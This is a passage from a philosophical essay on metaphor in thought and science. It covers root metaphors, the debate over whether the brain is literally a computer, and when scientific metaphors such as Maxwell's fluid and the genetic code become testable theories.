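The step from the third premise to the conclusion is also weak. A grammarian can define "noun" in a sentence full of nouns, and a dictionary can have an entry for "dictionary". Neither needs a position outside language, and a definition of metaphor that contains a metaphor can still be correct. Another commentary, *Concept and Metaphor in Derrida*, makes the bolder claim that metaphor by its nature evades concepts, so philosophers only have the concept of metaphor and not metaphor itself. But having only the concept wouldn't prevent them from saying what metaphor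 is, just as meteorologists can say what storms are with only the concept of a storm.

Derrida's argument does count against philosophers who want to remove every figure of speech from their language before they begin. Michael Morris reaches a similar conclusion in *Metaphor and philosophy* (2000). He argues that philosophy and the concept of metaphor presuppose each other, but that the concept is a problem for only one conception of philosophy.

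The argument applies more to commentary on the test sentence than to the sentence itself. Someone who explains that speakers "transferred" the word "flow" from water to electricity is using another old metaphor. But she could avoid that metaphor by saying that English speakers used the word for water first and for electricity later.

### Images of the whole world

Philosophers have also argued that metaphor is unavoidable for some very large questions. Stephen Pepper argued this in *World Hypotheses* (1942), and Hans Blumenberg made a related argument in *Paradigms for a Metaphorology* (published in German in 1960).

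1. People ask about the world as a whole, for example what kind of thing it is.
2. Nobody can observe the whole or compare it with anything outside it.
3. People need some answer anyway, to guide their research or their lives.
4. So they describe the whole in terms of a part they know, and they have no literal description to put in its place.

Pepper called the familiar part a *root metaphor*. He thought that the philosophical systems worth taking seriously had grown from four of them.

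| System | Root metaphor | The world according to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Formism | similar things, such as leaves on a tree | individual things that share forms |
| Mechanism | a machine | parts that act on one another by fixed laws |
| Contextualism | an event in its setting | changing events that make sense only in context |
| Organicism | an organic whole | fragments that turn out to belong to larger wholes |

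Pepper judged systems by their scope (how much they can account for) and their precision (how definitely they fit each fact). Animism, which explains events by spirits, failed on precision because a spirit might do anything. Pepper rated the four systems in the table about equal, and he thought nobody could refute one by assuming the categories of another.

Blumenberg studied what he called *absolute metaphors*, images that would lose their purpose if converted into concepts. The encyclopedia entry *Absolute metaphor* gives the example of the world as a theatre. Blumenberg took the idea of absolute metaphors from Immanuel Kant, who had noted that people picture a despotic state as a hand mill. The two do not look alike, but people can reason about how each works in the same way. Kant suggested that some ideas may not correspond directly to anything in experience, so people can think of them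 only through such images. One absolute metaphor can replace another. Someone who thinks of the world as a clock will look for its mechanism, but if she comes to think of it as a theatre, she may wonder what part she has to play.

This argument is narrower than the others because it doesn't rule out a literal account of a cat or a wire. It even depends on people knowing some parts of the world well enough to use them as models for the rest. The second premise is also less secure than it was. Cosmologists now describe the expansion of the universe with equations, which they test against the light of distant galaxies without standing outside the universe.

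Blumenberg could reply that measuring the expansion doesn't settle whether the world is a home or an accident. That is true, but this reply makes his claim hard to test. Whenever scientists find a measurable answer to a question about the world as a whole, he can say he meant a different kind of question. He has good evidence that people have relied on such images for centuries, but it is harder to show that they will always have to.

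This argument doesn't apply to the test sentence. An electrician can use an ammeter to check whether current is flowing through a wire, so she doesn't need an image of the whole world.

### Would any description still be better than another?

People sometimes infer that if all description is metaphorical, no description is better than any other. Nietzsche comes close to this view when he writes that an insect or a bird perceives a different world from ours, and that it is meaningless to ask which perception is more correct because we have no standard of correct perception.

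But people can compare two descriptions without comparing either with a thing in itself, by checking what each leads them to expect against what happens. Suppose a 12-volt battery drives 2 amperes through a 6-ohm resistor, and someone connects a second 6-ohm resistor in parallel with the first. Like the students in Gentner and Gentner's experiments, someone who pictures narrow pipes is likely to expect the current to fall, to 1 ampere, while someone who pictures a crowd at gates will expect it to rise, to 4. The meter shows 4 amperes, so although both people used a metaphor, only the second predicted the current correctly.

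Nietzsche tried to show with an example that such successes are hollow. If I make up a definition of "mammal", inspect a camel and announce that it is a mammal, I have found only what I put there myself, like a man who hides something behind a bush and then finds it. The platypus shows what is wrong with this argument. Naturalists chose to define mammals partly by their milk, but they could not choose whether the platypus produced any, and it took dissection to find out. In the 1820s the anatomist Johann Friedrich Meckel reported that he had found its milk glands, and others disputed what he had seen.

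Hesse accepted that the world doesn't come already divided into classes, but she denied that all classifications are equally good. Some serve a given purpose better than others. Favrin and Storari give the example of flowers. Their colour matters to most people but is of little use to a botanist, who can classify plants better by counting stamens. Classifications also have consequences that observation can contradict. Hesse remarks that it is easy to see what is wrong with "No lions here" when a lion is bounding towards us.

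For this reason she preferred to ask whether a metaphor is apt or misleading rather than whether it is literally true. Her answer avoids relativism, but it probably still needs some notion of truth. A metaphor can help win an election and still give a false account of crime. When a metaphor keeps producing correct predictions, as the crowd metaphor does for resistors, the natural explanation is that it gets something right about the circuit, namely that a second resistor gives the charge another path.

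If every description is a metaphor, then calling a description "only a metaphor" is no criticism of it. Someone who dismisses "the brain is a computer" as only a metaphor must either accept that some descriptions are literal or say what the comparison gets wrong.

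## Is "the brain is a computer" a metaphor, a theory or a fact?

Many people who say that the brain is a computer mean it literally. They think the brain computes in the same sense as a laptop, just as a heart pumps in the same sense as a bicycle pump. Others call the statement a metaphor or an analogy, and some think the dispute is only about what the word "computer" means.

### Programs as theories

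The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote in 1993, in a passage that Finley quotes, that computation "is not a metaphor but part of a literal description of cognitive activity". By computation he meant using rules to change symbols that stand for something. Someone who knows that all dogs bark and that Rex is a dog would be computing in this sense when they conclude that Rex barks. Pylyshyn thought that minds compute as literally as electronic computers do, so describing minds this way did not require borrowing the word from machines.

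Herbert Simon took a similar view in a letter to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who had called the mind as computer a metaphor in the subtitle of their paper. He replied that programs that simulate thought are psychological theories, as much as the differential equations of physics are physical theories. A differential equation specifies how fast a system is changing, given its present state, while a program specifies the next state because it runs in steps. Scientists can use either to predict what will follow from a known state, then test the prediction.

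This comparison supports only part of Simon's view. Newton's equations are a good theory of the planets, but the planets don't solve equations. A program might also be a good theory of how someone plays chess without the player running a program. Simon and Newell therefore asked for more than correct predictions. In a passage the philosopher Andrew Richmond quotes in *How Computation Explains*, they say that predicting that a rabbit will come out of the hat is not the same as understanding the trick, because we also want to know how the rabbit got there. A program explains how people solve problems only if it goes through the same processes they do.

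Simon and Newell believed that some of their programs met this standard. In 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what those words mean for a machine. Simon and Newell answered that they were using the words exactly as people use them about human beings.

### A definition from computer science

In 2022 the neuroscientist Blake Richards and the artificial intelligence researcher Timothy Lillicrap argued that the two sides use "computer" in different senses. Outside computer science, people usually mean an electronic machine that carries out one instruction after another on symbols in its memory. The brain isn't a computer in that sense, or even much like one, because huge numbers of its cells work at the same time and what it has learned is spread over many connections.

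According to Richards and Lillicrap, computer scientists use the word "computer" for any physical machinery that can in theory compute any *computable function*. A function pairs each input with an output, and it is computable if someone could find the output by following a finite list of instructions, as in long division. Researchers already write of computers made of DNA, which are nothing like laptops, and they don't seem to mean it metaphorically.

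Richards and Lillicrap think the brain is literally a computer in this sense, for two main reasons. A person with a pencil and paper can carry out any program, however slowly. Artificial neural networks can implement any computable function, and real networks of nerve cells are probably at least as capable. People's limited time, energy and memory don't count against this view, because laptops have limits of the same kind.

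The word "any" is important, because without it almost everything would be a computer. Suppose someone throws a ball upwards at 45 degrees and 10 metres a second. Ignoring air resistance, its height *y* after it has travelled *x* metres horizontally is

y = x − 0.098x²

You can find the value of this function when *x* is 5 by doing the sum, which gives 2.55, or by throwing the ball and measuring its height when it is five metres away. The ball's height also matches the function at every other distance until it lands. If computing only means turning inputs into outputs as some computable function describes, the ball computes, and so does every other object whose motion physicists can calculate. "The brain computes" would then be true, but it wouldn't distinguish the brain from a falling brick. Philosophers call this the *triviality problem*.

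If a computer must be universal, meaning able to compute any computable function, then the ball isn't one, because it can only trace the paths of thrown balls. But a simple pocket calculator isn't one either, because nobody can program it to sort a list of names. Universality is therefore the wrong test for whether the brain *computes*, which is what most cognitive scientists want to know, since a calculator certainly computes without being universal.

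### Rocks, stomachs and calculators

Richmond shows that any rock can pass the obvious test for a computer, which is whether its physical states match the stages of a computation. A calculator passes because, when someone enters 5 + 7, it goes from states that stand for 5 and 7 to a state that stands for 12. A rock passes if we let its state in one second stand for 5, its state in the next second for 7 and its state in the third for 12. By this test, the rock has added 5 and 7, and if we let the third state stand for 35 instead, it has multiplied them.

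Richmond points out two ways this would ruin computational explanations. Researchers who study colour vision disagree about which computation the brain performs on signals from the eye, but if it trivially performs all of them, one model cannot be right and another wrong. And if rocks can add, the fact that brains add cannot explain why people can do arithmetic and rocks cannot.

The rock is easier to exclude than the ball, because somebody chose what its states stand for after the event. If the second input had been 8, a calculator would have shown 13, but the rock would have done nothing different. We can therefore exclude the rock by requiring that a system would also have given the right outputs for other inputs. But the ball meets this requirement, because a faster throw produces a different curve that the equations also describe. The solar system meets it too. The philosopher Jack Copeland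 proposed that a system must also execute an algorithm, and argued that this excludes the solar system. *Does the solar system compute the laws of motion?* argues that Copeland's requirement doesn't exclude the solar system, and that philosophers should accept a limited version of the view that everything computes.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini instead asks what a system is for. His *Computing Mechanisms* (2007) defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings by a general rule. In a later summary, *Does Computation Require Representation?*, he explains that something has a function in this sense if it contributes to an organism's goals. A ball in flight or a hurricane usually does not contribute to any organism's goals.

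His 2015 book *Physical Computation* adds that a computation must be *medium-independent*, meaning that one can define it without mentioning any particular material. Engineers could in principle build an adding machine out of silicon chips, nerve cells or wooden levers. A review of the book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science contrasts this with digestion, which also has a function but requires breaking down actual food through particular chemical reactions.

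| | Behaves as some computable function describes | Can in theory compute any computable function | Computes on Piccinini's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown ball | yes | no | no, it has no function |
| Stomach | probably | no | no, the chemistry matters |
| Pocket calculator | yes | no | yes |
| Laptop | yes | yes | yes |
| Brain | probably | disputed | yes, if its signals are medium-independent |

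Piccinini's account gives sensible answers in the easy cases, but it is weaker as evidence about brains. In a review of *Physical Computation*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir lists the demands that the account is meant to satisfy. One is that it should count the right things as computing, including natural neural networks. If philosophers would reject any definition that left brains out, the fact that a definition includes them is no reason to believe that brains compute. Maley argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that "medium-independent" can mean two different things, and that the account fails on either meaning.

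### Who programs the brain?

In *Brains as Computers* (2022), the neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to the words "can in theory" in Richards and Lillicrap's definition. An engineer with enough electronic components can in theory build a circuit for any computable function, but a pile of components isn't a computer. Brette defines a computer as something a user can program, so that it computes a function by following the user's instructions, without anyone having to rebuild it.

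Brette thinks neural networks are universal only in the way the pile is. A modeller can turn one of McCulloch and Pitts's "A and B" neurons into an "A or B" neuron by lowering its threshold. In *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Brette explains that the modeller treats the threshold and the strengths of the connections as *parameters*, which he can set freely. The firing of the neurons is a *variable*, which changes only according to the model's rules. In a living brain the connections are variables too, because biological processes, rather than an outside modeller, change them.

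Wilder Penfield, the neurosurgeon who mapped how the surface of the brain corresponds to parts of the body, believed that the mind is separate from the brain and programs it, so for him the brain was literally a computer. Most neuroscientists reject this dualism. A programmer writes instructions with a goal in view, while natural selection preserves some random changes and not others, so evolution is not the programmer that some would say it is. The genome also doesn't list the strengths of the brain's connections. Brette argues that the brain doesn't program itself when it learns either, since a cat cannot program itself to play chess.

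Brette's objection works against the argument from neural networks, but less well against the one about pencil and paper. An adult can follow written instructions for an unfamiliar calculation without being rewired first. In 2022 Brette allowed that an educated person might be a computer in this literal but trivial sense. In 2026 he wrote that neither a brain nor a person can be a computer in any literal sense, because they are not programmable. The earlier view fits his own definition better, but it does little to explain perception, because cats and babies can see without following written instructions. Showing that seeing is also a calculation, but an unconscious one, would take a separate argument.

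Brette also warns against confusing a law with an algorithm. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes. A computer solves them in many small steps. The voltage in the cell changes smoothly, without going through those steps, so being able to simulate a nerve cell with a program doesn't show that the cell runs one.

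He thinks the comparison feels so natural because people first described machines in human terms. In the seventeenth century a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and only living things had "memory". Engineers later borrowed both words for machines, so a psychologist who describes remembering in terms of computer memory is using a word that originally applied to people.

### Too weak or too strong

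Finley thinks it is hard to interpret "the brain is a computer" so that it is both literally true and informative. If a computer is anything that turns inputs into outputs in a way that instructions could specify, the brain is one, but a thermometer may also do some computing. If a computer is a machine like a laptop, with a central processor, separate memory stores and an exact digital code, the claim implies many things about brains, but several of them are false, so she thinks it has to be a metaphor. The idea that the mind is the brain's software falls between these two readings. She calls this a metaphor as well, since people who use it understand the mind through what they know about programs.

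Finley considers the reply that "computer" here means only what brains and computers have in common, such as a short-term memory, a long-term memory and something that controls both. She answers that this is cherry-picking. If we choose those features because the brain has them, then calling the brain a computer only repeats what we already knew about the brain.

Her answer is right for that way of choosing the features, but there are other ways. Most people would now call "the heart is a pump" literally true, even though hearts have no handle and contain no metal. A pump moves a fluid by mechanical action. Nobody had to adjust that definition to fit the heart, and it leads to questions that anatomists can answer, such as which way the valves open and how much blood each beat moves. "The brain computes" could become literal in the same way if scientists settled on a definition of computing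 for other reasons and then found that brains met it. Piccinini's definition comes closest to this, except that it was required to include neural networks from the start.

### An analogy with a pocket calculator

Chirimuuta rejects the choice between literal truth and mere metaphor. She thinks computational models of the brain rest on a partial analogy. In *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models* she discusses David Marr's model of certain cells in the retina, which uses a mathematical function that helps to find the edges in an image. Marr held that the cells compute this function. Chirimuuta finds it useful to treat them as if they did, but thinks researchers should keep in mind the differences between the brain and a computer. For example, the nervous system lacks a computer's clear division between input, computation and output.

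Unlike Hesse, who held that the two sides of an analogy really share some properties, Chirimuuta thinks the similarities between brains and computers depend partly on what researchers want to know and which techniques they use. One advantage of her view is that neuroscientists can use computational models without first deciding whether Piccinini or one of his rivals is right about what computing is.

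Chirimuuta's case relies on the fact that such models simplify the brain, and Sprevak replied that we simplify calculators too. Addition is defined for every pair of numbers, but an eight-digit calculator cannot display the sum of 99,999,999 and 1, so strictly speaking it computes only a small part of addition. We idealise when we say that it adds, yet it is hard to think of a clearer case of something that literally computes. Sprevak's other example is a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. We say that the machine runs her program even though many compilers reorder the steps and replace some calculations with look-up tables, so the machine doesn't do exactly what she wrote.

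Chirimuuta agreed that simplification alone doesn't turn a description into an analogy. But engineers build a calculator so that its physical states match the arithmetic closely enough, and she asked why anyone should think evolution works like an engineer. Sprevak suggested that staying alive presents an animal with computational problems, and natural selection favours brains that solve them.

Her next argument seems to be her strongest. Engineers design digital computers so that the same program can run on different hardware. Nothing about evolution requires structure and function to be separate, and in living things they tend to depend heavily on each other. A model that ignores the brain's material may therefore only simulate what the brain does, as a weather model simulates a storm without producing rain. She limits this argument to digital computers and allows that brains may be more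 like analogue ones, in which structure and function are more closely connected.

Richmond thinks nobody needs to settle whether the brain computes. Hospital teams have improved how they transfer patients from surgery to intensive care by borrowing methods from Formula 1 pit crews, without needing a theory of what makes something a racing car. Engineers have similarly applied models of fluids to traffic jams. Richmond argues that computer science gives researchers a language for describing causes inside the brain, and that this is enough to explain its success. This explains well how the borrowing can work. But pit crews' methods are useful to hospitals because both tasks require several people to do different jobs quickly around one car or patient. If ideas from computing keep working for brains, it is reasonable to ask what brains and computers have in common.

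### The steam engine's governor

Tim van Gelder asked in the title of a 1995 paper what cognition might be, if not computation. He answered with the example of Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed steady when the load or the fire changes. An engineer could do this with a computer that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the steam valve. The governor doesn't follow this sequence. The engine turns an upright spindle that carries two hinged arms with weights at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open it again.

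Van Gelder described the arms with a differential equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and ω is the speed of the engine. The left side is the acceleration of θ. The three terms on the right describe what pushes the arms up, what pulls them down and what slows them.

- (nω)² cos θ sin θ is the outward swing from the spinning. The constant *n* relates the speed of the spindle to that of the engine.
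- (g/l) sin θ is the pull of gravity (*g*) on arms of length *l*.
- r dθ/dt is friction at the hinges, which grows with the speed at which the arms are moving up or down. Without it they would keep swinging past the right position.

When the arms have settled, the left-hand side and the friction are both zero, so the first two terms are equal, which gives cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns once a second, they settle at about 60 degrees. If the engine runs 10% faster, they rise towards 66 degrees, and the valve closes a little.

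A second equation describes how the engine's speed depends on the valve, and therefore on the arms. So the arms and the engine affect each other continuously rather than in separate steps. Van Gelder proposed that thinking might also be a continuous process, one that differential equations describe better than programs do.

Some experiments fit this proposal well. The neuroscientist Scott Kelso had people wag both index fingers. At a slow pace they could move the fingers either in phase or in opposite phases, but as they sped up, the opposite-phase pattern became unstable and the fingers switched to moving in phase. When they slowed down again, the opposite-phase pattern became possible only at a speed somewhat below the one at which it had broken down. Kelso and his colleagues predicted these details from a single differential equation for how far apart the two fingers are in their cycles.

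Critics doubted that the governor is as free of representations as van Gelder claimed. According to the psychologist François Tonneau, the philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. The valve responds to the angle, which stands in for the speed. Van Gelder thought the angle and the speed influence each other in too complex a way for "represents" to describe.

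A system governed by continuous equations can also be described as moving in discrete steps. In 2007 Randall Beer and two colleagues published a study of simulated creatures, some with only three nerve cells, that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food. The pairing sometimes switched without warning. Differential equations governed the cells, and the researchers let simulated evolution adjust them until the creatures did well. In one successful creature they examined, the cells kept returning to a few distinct patterns of activity, so the researchers could also describe it as a simple machine that switches from one state to another after each smell or reward. This supports the computer scientist Mitchell's claim in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, a reply to van Gelder, that a full account of cognition will need both kinds of description.

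Van Gelder's alternative also compares the mind with a machine, the governor, which is much older than the computer. *embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) finds the governor too simple and suggests the MONIAC, a computer that calculates with flowing water. Neither comparison will satisfy readers who dislike the computer metaphor because it comes from technology, and the MONIAC would bring back the hydraulic metaphor.

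### Will the computer go the way of the fountain?

Barrett and colleagues offer a reason for doubt that has nothing to do with definitions.

1. People have long compared the brain with the most advanced technology of their day.
2. Those comparisons turned out to be wrong.
3. The computer is the most advanced technology of our day.
4. So there is no reason to think that we have finally found the right comparison.

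The first premise is only roughly true, since the familiar list of machines has errors and some of the machines were already old. The second leaves out the comparisons that worked. In 1604 Johannes Kepler explained the eye as a kind of camera obscura, a dark room in which light from a small hole projects an upside-down picture on the opposite wall, and the eye does form such a picture on the retina. If we count eyes and hearts, the record of machine comparisons in biology looks much better. Barrett and colleagues could reply that they mean comparisons for the brain, but that leaves only a handful of cases, some of which were about nerves.

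The comparisons on the list were partly right. Nerves do carry electrical signals, as the telegraph comparison implied, though a nerve, unlike a plain wire, renews its signal along the way. Helmholtz's idea that a signal's effect depends on where it arrives is also still broadly accepted. Scientists dropped the fluid, the fixed wires and the operator at the switchboard. They have also dropped parts of the computer comparison, such as Simon's assumption that the mind does one thing at a time. If the past is a guide, they will probably drop more of it and keep the rest.

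The computer is also more general than the earlier machines. With enough memory, it can imitate a fountain, a telephone exchange or a governor, provided that someone can describe exactly how that machine works. So if scientists can describe some behaviour of the brain by a computable rule, a program can reproduce it. No earlier machine could do this, so the failure of earlier comparisons is a poor guide to whether this one will fail.

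But generality also makes it harder to test the claim that the brain is some kind of computer. Experimenters could refute the hydraulic theory by looking for the fluid and failing to find it. If one program gives the wrong account of memory, another may give the right one, so the failure doesn't refute the general claim. Evidence that brains can do things no program can do would count against it. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that they can, but nobody has convincingly demonstrated it. A program that imitates the brain does little to prove that the brain is a computer, since programs can also imitate storms, which are not computers.

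In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, a 2015 New York Times article, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that too many scientists had given up on the computer analogy and offered far too little in its place. The lack of a good alternative is a fair reason to keep using the analogy for now, but it isn't evidence that the brain computes, because the best available comparison can still be wrong.

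### Words and evidence

Richards and Lillicrap concluded that the debate is useless because the answer depends on how people define "computer". They are mostly right about the sentence "the brain is a computer". Two neuroscientists could agree about every fact of anatomy and still disagree about that sentence if one requires a computer to be programmable and the other requires it only to be universal in theory. But Richards and Lillicrap's conclusion doesn't apply to everything people argue about when they discuss whether the brain is a computer.

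| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the brain a computer? | Agreeing on a definition |
| Does the brain do one thing at a time? | Evidence, which shows that much of it works in parallel |
| Could a different material do the same job as nerve cells? | Evidence about which physical details affect thought and behaviour |
| Do programs or differential equations describe a given ability better? | Evidence, separately for each ability |
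| Are the patterns in a good model really in the brain? | Partly a philosophical argument about what models can tell us |

Chirimuuta and her critics disagree on the last question even where they accept the same experiments. In *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Haueis reports the philosopher Zoe Drayson's reply that scientists' practical goals may affect how they come to know something about the brain, but that doesn't stop it from being true. In the same symposium, Danielle Williams defends the view that *part* of cognition is computation. This is easier to believe than the view that all of it is, since long division could be a computation even if wagging one's fingers isn't.

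The word "computes" can obscure questions that evidence could answer. If a sound comes from 30 degrees to the right of a listener whose ears are 20 centimetres apart, it reaches her right ear about 0.3 milliseconds before her left. Neuroscientists say that her brain computes the position of the sound from this delay, and Brette asks what they mean. If they mean only that she can tell where the sound is, nobody disagrees, and "computes" adds nothing. They might instead mean that her brain performs separate operations in sequence, first finding the delay and then working out the direction, or that some of its activity *represents* the direction and so can be right or wrong. Both claims go beyond describing what she can do, and experimenters can investigate them. For example, they could look for brain activity that varies with the delay, alter that activity without changing the sound, and see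 whether she turns her head in a different direction.

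## When does a metaphor become a theory that can be tested?

Neuroscientists who say that the brain computes the position of a sound may not yet know exactly what they mean by "computes". The philosopher Richard Boyd thought scientists can have good reasons to use such a word anyway. In *Metaphor and theory change* (1979), he argued that even fairly mature sciences rely on *theory-constitutive metaphors*, which express claims that a theory cannot yet put in other words.

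A physics teacher who compares the atom with the solar system could also explain the atom without the comparison. Boyd's main examples came from cognitive psychology, where researchers in the 1970s described thinking as information processing and remembering as a search through labelled items. Unlike the teacher, they could not state these claims more literally.

Boyd started from Black's view that a metaphor does not convey a definite list of similarities. Poets can leave the list open, and a poet's metaphor goes stale if others keep repeating it. In science, hundreds of researchers may use the same metaphor, and they try to find out what the similarities are. Boyd therefore thought that a scientific metaphor can refer to features of what it describes that nobody understands yet, and that research gradually makes the metaphor more precise.

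Ordinary words can also refer to things people don't understand. People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. On the *causal theory of reference*, their word referred to water because contact with water had led them to use it, whatever they believed about water. "Memory search" might refer to a real process in the same way, even if psychologists are wrong about much of it.

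But some scientific terms refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. If a term refers to whatever prompted its use, then "phlogiston" refers to oxygen, which caused much of what they observed, and the chemists were right that phlogiston exists. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, adapted Boyd's idea to avoid this conclusion, though he was unsure whether Boyd would approve. On his account, a term refers to something if scientists eventually find a thing roughly similar to what the metaphor implies, and to nothing otherwise. This allows a metaphor to fail, but whether it does depends on how close a match counts as "roughly similar".

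The historian of science Thomas Kuhn replied to Boyd in the same volume. A blog post, *Thomas Kuhn* (2011), summarises his main example, the word "planet". After Copernicus, astronomers stopped counting the moon as a planet and started counting the earth. Students then learned the word from different examples, and the features that mattered changed from wandering among the fixed stars to going around the sun.

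Boyd would describe this as progress towards categories that "cut the world at its joints". Kuhn doubted that the world has joints that scientists could identify independently of their language. Both agreed that a metaphor can start research without a list of similarities. Without such a list, though, refining a metaphor can look much like reinterpreting it whenever it fails.

### A working test

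By one standard, a metaphor becomes a testable theory only when it yields claims about the target that could turn out to be false, and the source alone does not guarantee that those claims are true.

Newton's followers thought of light as a stream of tiny particles. If water attracts a particle as it reaches the surface, the particle's path bends, and the predicted angles match the observed ones. Physicists already knew the angles, so this was weak evidence for the particles. But the attraction should also make light travel about a third faster in water than in air, while under the rival wave theory it should travel about a quarter slower. The particle picture was therefore a testable theory, and Léon Foucault showed it was false in 1850, when he compared the speeds and found that light is slower in water.

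Suppose someone says that memory is a store and concludes that people can remember only what they have stored. A psychologist shows him people who confidently remember things that never happened. If he answers that this isn't really remembering, he is protecting his claim by definition, and no experiment on memory could count against it.

Signal detection theory passes this test, as it passed Hempel's test for empty vocabulary. The next four cases are harder to judge.

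### Maxwell's imaginary fluid

Michael Faraday pictured lines of force running through the space around magnets and electric charges. The lines showed the direction of the force at each point, and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wanted to represent its strength too. In "On Faraday's Lines of Force", read to the Cambridge Philosophical Society in 1855 and 1856, he treated both electric and magnetic lines as filaments of a flowing fluid (Tripodi, 2023).

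Maxwell's fluid is incompressible and has no weight or inertia. It appears from nothing at points called sources and vanishes at points called sinks. The inverse-square law follows from these properties in a few steps.

1. A source produces a volume *S* of fluid every second.
2. The fluid cannot pile up anywhere, so the same volume *S* crosses every sphere around the source each second, however large the sphere.
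3. The fluid spreads equally in all directions, so it crosses every part of the sphere at the same speed. A sphere of radius *r* has an area of 4πr².
4. The speed is the volume per second divided by the area: v = S/(4πr²).

If the source produces one cubic metre a second, the fluid moves at about 8 centimetres a second one metre away and about 2 centimetres a second two metres away. Doubling the distance reduces the speed to a quarter. The force from a small electric charge weakens in the same way, so the speed of the fluid can represent the strength of the force.

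Maxwell also imagined that the fluid moves through a medium that resists it in proportion to its speed. If *k* measures the resistance, the pressure at a distance *r* from the source is kS/(4πr). Like electrical potential, this pressure is inversely proportional to the distance rather than to its square.

| Imaginary fluid (source) | Electric charges at rest (target) |
|---|---|
| point where fluid appears | positive charge |
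| point where fluid vanishes | negative charge |
| direction and speed of flow | direction and strength of the force |
| pressure | potential, now measured in volts |
| medium that resists the flow less | insulator that conducts lines of force more easily |

The fluid metaphor fails the test. The inverse-square law follows from geometry for the fluid, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb had already measured it for charges in the 1780s. Nobody concluded that electricity is heat when William Thomson showed that the steady flow of heat obeys the same equations, with temperature in place of potential.

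Maxwell called the fluid "a collection of imaginary properties" and wrote that the chief merit of his scheme was that "it does not, even in appearance, account for anything". He used it because he thought a bare formula makes physicists lose sight of the phenomena, while a physical hypothesis makes them blind to facts that don't fit it. He could avoid both dangers by reasoning with a clear picture that he openly treated as imaginary.

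His second picture, in "On Physical Lines of Force" (1861–62), made a stronger claim. It described magnetism by a medium of tiny spinning vortices, with small particles between them that worked like ball bearings. The medium was elastic, so waves could travel through it. According to WordDisk's *On Physical Lines of Force*, Maxwell used an 1856 electrical measurement by Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch to connect the speed of these waves with the speed of light. Heimann (1970), in *Maxwell and the modes of consistent representation*, distinguishes two very different physical models in Maxwell's work, both based on Faraday's concepts.

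Maxwell calculated that the waves would travel at about 310,700 kilometres a second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light as about 314,900. Maxwell's calculation relied on Weber and Kohlrausch's measurements of electric charge, not light, so the two numbers could easily have been far apart. He had some freedom in the calculation, because he had to assume how the medium responds to being stretched and twisted. Even so, this is the kind of claim the test requires, and the close match suggested that light is an electromagnetic wave.

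In 1865 Maxwell derived the same speed from his equations without the vortices, though he still believed that some medium fills space. Heinrich Hertz, who produced electromagnetic waves in the laboratory in the late 1880s, remarked that Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations. In the early twentieth century most physicists gave up the medium as well.

One of the equations still has the form of the imaginary fluid. The total electric field through any closed surface equals the charge *Q* inside it divided by a constant, ε₀. For a sphere around a small charge, that means E × 4πr² = Q/ε₀, so

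E = Q/(4πε₀r²)

This is the formula for the fluid's speed, with Q/ε₀ in place of *S*. Physicists still call the total field through a surface the "flux", from the Latin for flowing, although nothing flows out of a charge at rest.

### A code with 64 entries

In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote that chromosomes contain a "code-script" for the whole development of an organism. He wanted to explain how anything so small could specify so much. His example was Morse code, whose two signs, dot and dash, give 30 different signals in groups of up to four (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). The example showed that a small molecule could hold a great deal of variety, but Schrödinger did not say which molecule it was or what its signs stood for.

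James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, and the physicist George Gamow soon turned the metaphor of a genetic code into a counting problem. DNA has four kinds of base, and proteins consist of about twenty kinds of amino acid. Single bases could specify only 4 amino acids and pairs only 16, but groups of three allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, which is more than enough. Gamow proposed in 1954 that amino acids fit into gaps along the double helix, so that the groups of bases specifying neighbouring amino acids overlap.

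The idea that the genetic code overlaps could be tested, and it turned out to be wrong. If each group of three bases starts one base after the last, four bases fix two neighbouring amino acids, so at most 4⁴ = 256 of the 400 possible pairs of neighbours can occur. In 1957 Sydney Brenner examined the protein sequences known at the time and showed that the amino acids in them had too many different neighbours for any code of this kind.

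Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel published a more elegant proposal in the same year. If a cell reads bases in threes and nothing marks where each group begins, it might start in the wrong place. They suggested that only some triplets stand for amino acids, and that reading these from the wrong place always gives triplets that stand for nothing. AAA can't stand for an amino acid, because AAAAAA reads as AAA from any starting point. The same goes for the other three triplets that repeat a single base. The remaining 60 fall into 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. A code can use only one triplet from each set, so it can have at most 20, which is the number of amino acids.

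In 1961 the biochemists Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei refuted the scheme. They prepared an extract of bacteria that could make protein without living cells and added artificial RNA, a relative of DNA, made entirely of the base uracil (U). They ran the experiment with one radioactive amino acid after another to find out which went into the protein, and only phenylalanine did. Crick and his colleagues reported evidence that year that cells do read bases in threes, so UUU stands for phenylalanine, though under the scheme it should have stood for no amino acid.

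By 1966 biochemists had worked out the table of 64 triplets, or *codons*. Of these, 61 stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a protein. Researchers can check each entry separately in a laboratory, and none of them follows from how Morse code or ciphers work. Biologists have also found exceptions, such as UGA, which normally marks an end but stands for the amino acid tryptophan in human mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food.

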